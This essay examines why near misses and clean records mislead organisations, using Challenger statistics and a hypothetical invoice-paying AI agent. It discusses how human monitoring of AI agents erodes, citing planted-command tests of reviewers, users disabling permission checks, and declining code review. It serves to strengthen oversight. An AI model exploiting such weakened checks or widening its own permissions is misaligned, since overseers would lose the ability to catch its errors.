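Someone could write the entries in the middle column without lying. Only the claim about human oversight is really doubtful, since a person did stop the payment but the company had not arranged for anyone to do so. A manager who reads those entries sees a month with 2,000 payments and a loss of 36 cents, but under the written limit that month had three serious errors, and the company had said it would tolerate none.

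### Why a harmless result looks like a good decision

Part of the problem is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. The classic evidence comes from the experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), where readers knew the result as well as everything relevant that the decision-maker had known.

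Their first experiment had 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. When the operation succeeded, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average. When the man died, they rated the same decision −0.05. Across all the matched cases, the students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good, even though each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer.

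Baron and Hershey also gave 40 people a set of simple gambles, because the students in the medical cases might have suspected that the physician knew more than the page told them. People were told to imagine a fair roulette wheel and a decision-maker with no extra information. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the $200 instead. People rated that choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

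People can show the bias even when they disapprove of it. Baron and Hershey asked eight students from their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet all seven showed the bias. In a later experiment with 29 people, the researchers analyzed ratings only from those who had said that outcomes should not count, and these people still rated successful decisions higher.

These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their analysis plan and then repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, which is closer to real life, where a reviewer sees a single outcome. On the same scale from 3 to −3, people rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. For decisions by a physician, the gap was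 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

Participants in the replication also tended to say that they should take the outcome into account, which was unexpected given the 1988 study. Their average answers were above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that they should not, and even they rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). So a company can't assume that its reviewers would agree, if asked, that a refund is irrelevant to whether the agent should have paid twice.

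The replication was limited to a single scenario and, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome. Nobody can therefore tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from people blaming failures and how much comes from people excusing successes, which is the effect that matters for near misses.

A company should still consider results. Baron and Hershey accept that people can learn from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, just as they can learn about the share of red cards in an unknown deck by drawing from it. An agent that pays 2,000 invoices a month makes such a series of decisions, so its results are evidence of its error rate. The bias occurs when a reviewer takes the return of $6,200 as evidence that the company's controls are sound.

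### How people read a near miss

A near miss can look like either a success or a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck, depending on the version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed. The NASA participants showed this pattern too, although the agency's history might have been expected to make them more critical of the lucky manager.

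Dillon and Tinsley then tested what people do after reading about a near miss. In one experiment, they showed everyone the same data about failures and gave one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information chose riskier options than people without it.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of how likely a failure was. They rejected the more innocent explanation that a danger that has come close several times without doing harm may be smaller than the experts think, so taking more risk makes sense. If they are right, the furniture maker's manager could leave the estimated error rate unchanged in the company's risk register and still feel comfortable raising the agent's payment limit.

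Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave participants scenarios about a hurricane threatening their home, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, or a storm approaching an oil rig. The participants varied in their real expertise with such hazards. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk. Recognizing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged people to take precautions.

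In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. If a row of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is well protected or that it was nearly destroyed. Dillon thinks a near miss mainly changes how dangerous the event feels, and she warns that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act. The wording of the furniture maker's log therefore matters. "Duplicate refunded, no loss" encourages readers to see the near miss as resilient, while an entry saying the company would have lost $6,200 if the supplier had kept quiet encourages them to see it as vulnerable.

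*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) soon brought the finding to people who work on computer security. One reader there gave the example of a security team that detects ten thousand probes of its network, none successful. The team can report that the attackers never got in, or that they will find a weakness sooner or later.

In these experiments, Tinsley and colleagues count only "chance-dependent good outcomes" as near misses, a narrower definition than the one that suits an AI log. The duplicate payment and the misread amount clearly qualify, but the forged invoice does not, because a planned check stopped it. A manager who feels somewhat reassured by that check is partly right, though the experiments can't show how reassured the manager should be.

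How solid is the effect? Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, though it does extend to professionals. Newswise describes further studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin in which risk experts and members of the public alike took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. Work by others is more mixed:

- Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, ran four studies and connected the risky choices to base-rate neglect, the habit of giving the details of one case more weight than the general frequency of failure.
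- Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they were uncertain what others would do. Near-losses did not change how individuals valued the insurance by themselves.
- Dow and Cutter studied real evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. According to Dillon, they found that the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in what people decided about Fran.

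On balance, people do seem to count near misses as successes, though how strongly probably depends on the setting. None of these experiments asked people to judge mistakes made by an AI system, so applying them to an invoice agent is an extrapolation. The tendency could be weaker for an agent, because people may forgive a machine less easily than a colleague and so be more alert to its near misses. It could also be stronger, because an agent's errors are scattered among thousands of correct payments, and each one is easier to dismiss than a storm that just missed the house.

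### Which near misses organizations learn from

Laboratory studies show how individuals respond to a short text. Airline records can be used to test whether whole organizations learn, because airlines have recorded accidents and lesser incidents for decades. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American data on 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. It used a statistical model for counts of rare events that compares each airline with its own record over time.

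Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents that carried no clear warning of serious danger. The study can't prove that the obvious danger caused the learning, because a frightening incident may also bring in regulators and journalists. But it does show that keeping records was not enough, even in an industry with an exceptional safety record and strong reasons to learn.

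The furniture maker's 36-cent error is an incident of this kind. Two swapped digits are easier to overlook than the forged invoice, which will get attention because everyone understands fraud. The company will probably learn from the swapped digits only if someone has to write down the cause.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, as Georgetown University reports it, helps with deciding what to record because it covers any occurrence short of an accident that affected, or could have affected, safe operation. Under such a definition, employees can make an entry without first judging how close the company came to a loss. This is useful because a harmless ending misleads people about how close the loss was. Someone can sort the entries by severity afterwards.

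A log also depends on people's willingness to use it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's study of anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor, meaning roughly that people saw safety as a low priority. Reporting improved when the agency stressed safety over other goals and emphasized how much a project mattered. A drop in reported near misses can therefore be a bad sign. If the furniture maker logs twelve in spring and two in autumn, the agent may have become more accurate, or the clerks may have learned that reports of returned payments are unwelcome.

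Tinsley has since argued that organizations ignore near misses sometimes because of bad leadership, but also because of basic psychology. If so, even honest managers need some protection from their own reactions. One simple precaution would be to split each log entry into a description of the event and its outcome. The clerk first records what the agent did, what the limit allowed and which safeguards were still in place when the agent scheduled the payment. A reviewer rates the severity from that description alone and only then learns whether the money was lost. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work that gives this some support, in which people showed less outcome bias when researchers drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgement.

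The order of the two steps would especially affect the result for the duplicate payment. A reviewer who knows only that $6,200 was paid twice, and that no check caught it, would have to call it a serious error. The agent would then lose automatic approval, even though the supplier had already returned the money.

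## What a period without accidents shows about risk

Suppose the furniture maker fixes the faults that caused its wrong payments, and its log then stays empty for months. Somebody will eventually propose checking the agent less. The empty log is evidence for that proposal, and its strength depends on how many payments the log covers, whether anything has changed in the meantime, and how carefully anyone was looking for errors.

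### The highest accident rate that fits a clean record

Let p be the probability of an accident in a single trial, such as a shuttle flight or a payment. The probability of one safe trial is 1 − p, and the probability of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean run would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

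Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out death rates above 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a rate of 2 percent is still quite possible.

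NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident without losing a shuttle. The exact equation gives an upper limit of 11.7 percent per flight, and the approximation gives 12.5 percent. So the record was compatible with losing about one shuttle in nine flights.

For an AI agent with 10,000 clean actions, the upper limit on the accident rate is 0.03 percent. If the company then lets the agent take 10 million actions, that limit allows for up to 3,000 accidents, though the true number could be zero. To rule out a rate above one accident per 10 million actions, the company needs about 30 million clean actions.

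The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, found that some people at NASA believed the risk of losing a shuttle was much lower than the shuttle's record could support. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

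The 24 safe flights did little to settle this disagreement. NASA had a 79 percent chance of such a run if the engineers were right and an over 99.9 percent chance if management was right, so the run favoured management's figure by a factor of less than 1.3. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to rule out the engineers' figure by the 5 percent convention, and about 300,000 to establish management's.

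Both groups were probably too optimistic. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report on a NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At 1 in 10, NASA had only an 8 percent chance of flying 24 times without a loss. The study's risk figures are estimates from a computer model that NASA built with knowledge of both shuttle accidents. But they fit the upper limit, and they suggest that the clean record before Challenger was largely luck.

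A more detailed study before the Challenger launch would probably not have revealed the full danger. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimate that the real risk was about five times what such a study would have shown, mainly because people understood some of the dangers only after the two shuttle accidents.

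### When earlier trials stop counting

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the agent's 10,000 clean actions were payments on invoices from only 50 suppliers, each with its own layout. If dangerous errors depend on the layout, the company has tested only 50 independent cases, and the formula gives 3/50, meaning the agent could still make such errors on up to 6 percent of new layouts. When one of those layouts arrives, the agent may misread every invoice that uses it, so many accidents would happen close together.

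The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. After flying over 60 missions since Challenger without losing a shuttle, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that this raised the risk of losing a crew by about 80 percent. The earlier flights had used tanks made with the old process, so their safety record did not reflect the added risk.

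Companies change their AI agents far more often than NASA changed its tanks:

- **A new model version.** If the old model took 9,000 of the clean actions and the new one took 1,000, the upper limit for the new model by itself is 0.3 percent, ten times the figure for the combined record.
- **New permissions.** An agent that has only paid existing suppliers has never had the chance to add a fraudulent one. If the company lets it edit supplier accounts, it has no trials at all of that kind of mistake.
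- **Higher stakes.** A higher payment limit makes each error potentially more expensive. It may also make errors more frequent, because larger payments make the agent a more attractive target for fraud.

An accident record also depends on people noticing accidents and counting them. Feynman gives an example from the space shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades tended to crack. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, but people defending the shuttle's certification proposed counting only blades that had broken completely. The engines had a perfect record only under that definition, though Feynman concedes that frequent inspection might make the cracks harmless.

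### A year of shrinking review

A company can also get a clean record by checking less. After the duplicate payment, the furniture maker stopped approving its agent's payments automatically, so an employee now reviews all 2,000 monthly payments before they go out. Suppose the repairs have reduced serious errors to one per 20,000 payments, or 0.1 a month on average, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of those in the payments she reviews.

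There is a 76 percent chance that she catches nothing in the first quarter, and a manager who sees no catches decides that she can review a random half of the payments. She catches nothing in the next quarter either, so he cuts the share again, and then once more, although the agent has not changed.

| Quarter | Share reviewed | Serious errors caught per month | Serious errors missed per month | Chance that the quarter passes without a missed error |
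|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.045 | 0.055 | 85% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0775 | 79% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.009 | 0.091 | 76% |

By the end of the year, serious errors get past the reviewer nine times as often as at the start. The fourth quarter will still probably pass without a missed error, as each of the others did. The company can expect 0.7 missed errors over the whole year, so it has about a 50 percent chance of having none. The chance that it will believe it had none is somewhat higher, because a supplier who is paid twice may not report it.

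If the company had reviewed everything all year, it would have had an 89 percent chance of a year without an accident. Such a year is therefore only weak evidence that the current level of review is safe. At 10 percent review, the company should expect a missed error about every 11 months, so a second year at that level would more likely than not include at least one.

Meanwhile, recorded catches fall from 0.09 to 0.009 a month, and a manager who looks only at that number could conclude that the agent has become ten times more reliable. Dividing catches by payments reviewed would correct this impression, since the expected rate is 4.5 per 100,000 in every quarter. But by the fourth quarter the reviewer would catch a serious error only about once in nine years, so in practice the manager would have zero catches to divide by the 600 payments reviewed that quarter.

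### The extra information in near misses

Under full review, the reviewer catches nine serious errors for every one she misses. Each catch is a near miss, so a company that counts near misses can estimate the agent's error rate from far more events than a company that counts only accidents.

Feynman made the same argument about rockets. If the risk of losing a shuttle really were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see only perfect flights and could not calculate a precise figure from them. If the risk were much higher, a reasonable number of flights would show problems and near failures, as NASA's flights had, and NASA could use these to estimate the risk with ordinary statistics.

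The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk.

NASA officials replied that these figures came from unmanned rockets and that crewed flight relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman objected that the same officials also appealed to history when they cited the high success rate of crewed missions.

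He made his own rough estimate from the main engines' failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Engineers had studied the failures and fixed many of the causes, so the engine had probably improved. He guessed that there would be one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds a mission, that meant a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000.

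Near misses can also show that the people in charge do not understand the system. NASA officials saw that gas had burned a shuttle O-ring only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The beam was not supposed to crack, so the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody knew why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could be sure that it would not be three times deeper on the next one.

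The O-ring damage could also indicate when the danger was greatest. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, lists 23 earlier flights (NASA lost the boosters of one other flight at sea). Seven of them had O-ring damage in the joints between segments, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest and the warmest of the seven each had two damaged rings, and the others had one, so anyone looking only at these flights would see no clear link between temperature and damage.

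The 16 undamaged flights all launched at 66°F or above. The Presidential Commission counted damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest of the 23 was about 1 in 250.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used these records in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, which the managers had needed to know that night. They first estimated how damage depended on temperature and then how likely damage was to end in catastrophe. The estimated probability was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with at least 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The count of accidents gave only a single limit of 12 percent for all launches, regardless of temperature, so it provided no reason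 to wait for a warmer day.

No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so a forecast for 31°F had to extend the pattern far beyond the data, and the result depends on how that is done. Simonoff leaves out the unusual flight at 75°F and gets a 96 percent chance that any given O-ring would be damaged at 31°F, though he warns that this is an extrapolation. His figure doesn't contradict the 13 percent chance of catastrophe, because damage was much more common than catastrophe. The analysts also knew in hindsight that temperature had mattered, although Boisjoly and others had warned about the cold before the launch.

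In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, Cherry reprints the introduction to the 1989 article and asks what would have happened if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two. Even the incomplete plot might then have suggested that cold was dangerous. With so few near misses, a manager could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from a chance pattern in the data. Including the undamaged flights would have guarded against that mistake.

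The furniture maker's log has the same weakness if it contains only errors. Suppose the agent processed 200 scanned paper invoices and 1,800 electronic ones, and misread five amounts in each group. It misread scans at nine times the rate of electronic invoices, but the log would show only five errors for each.

### How much less checking a clean record justifies

The manager has good reasons for wanting to reduce review. Reviewing every payment costs wages that the company could spend on a better safeguard, and ignoring the results of years of careful checking would be irrational. He can work out how much to reduce review with a Bayesian calculation, which updates an initial belief with evidence.

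Suppose the company's tests before deployment led it to expect one serious error per 5,000 payments. It was unsure of that figure and is willing to give it about as much weight as 5,000 payments' worth of experience. (In technical terms, its belief is a gamma distribution with shape 1.) The updated estimate of the error rate is then:

(1 + serious errors caught) / (5,000 + 0.9 × payments reviewed)

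The 0.9 accounts for the tenth of errors that the reviewer misses. Unreviewed payments add nothing, since an error among them may never be found.

The company also needs a standard for how many errors it will let through. With full review and an error rate of one in 5,000, it expected to miss one serious error per 50,000 payments, and it accepted this. The table shows how much it must review to stay at that level after various periods in which the reviewer has caught no serious errors:

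| Record so far | Estimated serious errors | Review needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 100% |
| One quarter, all payments reviewed | 1 in 10,400 | 88% |
| One year, all payments reviewed | 1 in 26,600 | 52% |
| Two years, all payments reviewed | 1 in 48,200 | 4% |
| One year, review falling from 100% to 10% | 1 in 15,000 | 78% |

After two clean years of full review, the company could reduce the reviewer's work to 80 payments a month, fewer than the random sample of 100 it started with. Anyone who insisted on full review then would need a reason other than caution. But one clean quarter justifies cutting review only to 88 percent of payments, and the manager cut it to 50 percent. His later cuts also meant that he gathered evidence more slowly, so at the end of the year he is reviewing 10 percent of payments when his record justifies cutting review only to 78 percent.

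If the reviewer finds one serious error during a fully reviewed year, the share of payments she needs to review rises from 52 to 82 percent. This sensitivity is useful because an agent that makes one serious error per 20,000 payments has only about a 12 percent chance of getting through two years of full review without being caught. If it does, the company will relax its checks too far, although its decision will have been reasonable given the misleading evidence.

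These percentages depend on the starting belief, and a manager could choose one that gives the answer he wants. Refusing to state one doesn't solve the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can give conflicting advice when nothing has gone wrong yet. It also warns against using the 95 percent upper limit as a cautious estimate in later decisions. After one fully reviewed clean year, that limit would be about one error in 7,200 payments. If a human clerk makes one in 10,000, a company relying on the limit would keep the clerk, although its best estimate for the agent is one in 26,600.

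The case for less checking also weakens quickly when conditions change. Suppose the company replaces the model after two clean years and judges that each payment by the old model counts as a tenth as much evidence as a payment by the new one. The review it needs then rises from 4 percent back to 90 percent. The weight of a tenth is a guess, but the company can't avoid guessing, because keeping review at 4 percent in effect assumes that the two models are the same. If the company instead keeps the model but raises the payment limit tenfold, it may want errors to get through only a tenth as often, and even full review would fall just short of that standard.

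An independent group tested every version of the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would. According to Feynman, this testing had found unexpected errors only about six times in all the programming for the shuttle. That record seemed to justify relaxing the checks, and some managers suggested that the expensive tests could be cut so late in the program. Feynman opposed this because new payloads kept requiring changes to the software, and a small change in one part could cause errors in another. If NASA wanted to save money, he wrote, it should accept fewer change requests and keep testing each change fully. The furniture maker has a similar choice, since it can qualify for a lower level of review much sooner if it keeps one model for two years than if it upgrades every few months.

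## Early signs in the way companies check AI work

The furniture maker's calculations were based on its reviewer catching nine in ten serious errors. A real company would have to measure its reviewer's catch rate, which could fall without anyone noticing. But the software that companies use to supervise AI often records who approved an action and how quickly, which exceptions are still open, and which alerts somebody has closed. Companies can use these records to spot weaker checking before an accident happens.

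Each of the signs below can also have an innocent cause, so a company needs another measurement to decide what the sign means.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent cause | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything, and faster than before | Approval rate and median seconds per review, for each type of action | The work has become simpler or more accurate | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
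| More actions run under automatic approval | Share of actions, grouped by the harm each could do | People now watch whole tasks instead of single steps | The share of the agent's errors that people stop in time |
| Managers renew exceptions without new evidence | Share of renewals that cite nothing newer than the previous renewal | Nothing relevant has changed and the repair is on schedule | Changes to the system since the evidence, and missed repair dates |
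| Staff close alerts without investigating | Share of alerts closed with no note, search or linked ticket | Staff recognize a known false alarm | A full investigation of a random sample of closed alerts |
| Permissions widen after a quiet period | Date and stated reason for each change, beside recent tests and incidents | A new task needs the access | Whether the reason still holds without the quiet period |
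| Incident reports say "no impact" and stop there | Share of reports with no cause, no plausible worst outcome and no repair | The event could not have become serious | How often the same cause returns |

Most of these checks take a company little effort. If a security team reopens 60 closed alerts at random and finds 60 false alarms, the formula for clean records gives an upper limit of about 5 percent for the share of closed alerts that were real. A team that closes 10,000 alerts a year could still be closing 500 real ones.

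Exceptions are harder to judge because renewing one is often reasonable. Suppose a supplier's delivery system breaks down, and the furniture maker lets its agent pay that supplier without delivery records until the system is repaired. The finance director renews this exception every month. Her third renewal needs no new evidence if the supplier still expects to finish the repair on the original date. If the date has slipped three times and the monthly invoices have grown from $2,000 to $20,000, the risk has changed since she first approved the exception, but she is still relying on her original reason.

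When incidents are reported as having "no impact", a company can compare their causes instead of their consequences. Three harmless incidents may be bad luck if their causes are unrelated, but if they share a cause, nobody fixed the problem after the first two reports.

### Approval rates and planted errors

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

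Testing whether reviewers notice dangerous commands requires showing them one. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer could approve 99.9 percent of commands, so the 97 percent figure doesn't show that users were careless. The higher rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that users were looking for danger, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

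Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a program that screens each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

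Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop supports fatigue as a cause, but fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five out of six commands even at the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands.

If the furniture maker's reviewer were this inattentive, they would miss about as many serious errors reading every payment as a careful reviewer would reading one in ten. A clean year would also be much weaker evidence that serious errors are rare. On the assumptions used earlier, it would support an estimate of one serious error in about 8,300 payments, instead of one in 26,600.

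Checking invoices differs from approving shell commands, though, and the testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making automatic mode the default. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in automatic mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

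Many Claude Code users bypassed the prompts by writing standing rules that allow certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

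These figures show that permissions widened, but not why. Some users probably felt reassured after weeks without trouble, which would be the start of drift. Others were tired of clicking to approve actions. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted automatic mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. A company could distinguish the two causes by asking for approval only before risky actions. Tired users would then have less reason to write new rules, but reassured users would probably keep writing them.

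### More automatic approval with more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

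Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting.

Following an agent's whole task could well be better supervision than approving each command. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow report. If she approves 40 commands one at a time, each may look harmless, and she may not notice that the agent has begun to change how the report calculates tax. If she follows the whole task, she can see that the agent has gone into the wrong part of the program and stop it. She also makes fewer decisions, so she can give more thought to each one.

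But a higher interruption rate doesn't always mean closer attention. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), which is consistent with closer attention. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had received enough help.

Anthropic also counts interruptions per turn, and turns can differ in length. In a hypothetical example, a new user whose turns average 5 actions interrupts 5 percent of turns, or once per 100 actions. An experienced user whose turns average 20 actions interrupts 9 percent of turns, or about once per 222 actions. The experienced user's interruption rate is almost twice as high per turn but less than half as high per action.

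The experienced users may also be unusual people who trusted the agent from the beginning. The analysis of automatic approval covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. The Decoder gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, summarizing the finding as experienced users granting the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

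Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the customers' rise as good news. Both interpretations may be correct, since the agent improved and the two measures differ, but they show that a count of interruptions can't by itself distinguish good supervision from bad. A better measure is how many of the agent's errors people stopped in time. An agent that made ten serious errors, nine of which people stopped, was better supervised than one that made ten errors and was interrupted 50 times for being slow.

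Stopping an agent midway is also useless once it has done something irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if the furniture maker's agent sends payments, nearly everything important it does is irreversible. For those payments, more automatic approval would be a bad sign even if the clerks interrupted the agent twice as often.

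### Twice the output and a flat revert rate

Most of this evidence concerns individual programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to checking across an entire mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

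The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but human review did not keep up:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
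| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. If these figures cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number with a written comment rose by about two thirds. Reviewers were therefore doing at least as much work as before, but they spread it over far more code. The typical reviewer handled the increase by approving about twice as many pull requests without comment.

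He and colleagues found no matching decline in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points, and they note that it is weak evidence of quality once the review before merging has become more lenient. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is better evidence, and it fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same codebase than a new feature.

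These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse. If a large fraction of the unreviewed changes had broken the product, the revert rate should have jumped as engineers undid them. The researchers looked for other signs of empty output and found none. The median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

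The number of failures can grow even when the revert rate stays flat. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and later reverts 20, and then merges 2,000 and reverts 40, the rate stays at 2 percent while twice as many bad changes reach customers. In the study, reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, so developers had more reverts to deal with even though each change was less likely to be reverted.

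A change is also reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. An engineer may simply patch a faulty tax calculation, for example. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands may cause no trouble until someone has to alter it two years later. He et al. say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that they can't rule out harm to quality. The company could reduce this uncertainty by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of merged changes that no human had reviewed.

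Time per review, measured from the first human review to the merge, would have been a misleading sign of how carefully reviewers at this company checked AI code. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer by that measure than other changes of similar size by the same author, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. Some reviewers were examining AI code more carefully, but the delay came partly from a queue, and a shrinking share of all pull requests received comments.

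Fast approval can also have a harmless explanation. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than those written by humans, and suggested that they may be narrower and so easier to assess. For four of the five agents, pull requests drew more comments than human ones did. *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review, and contributions from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A company can check for this pattern by comparing review times for authors who know the code with those for authors who don't.

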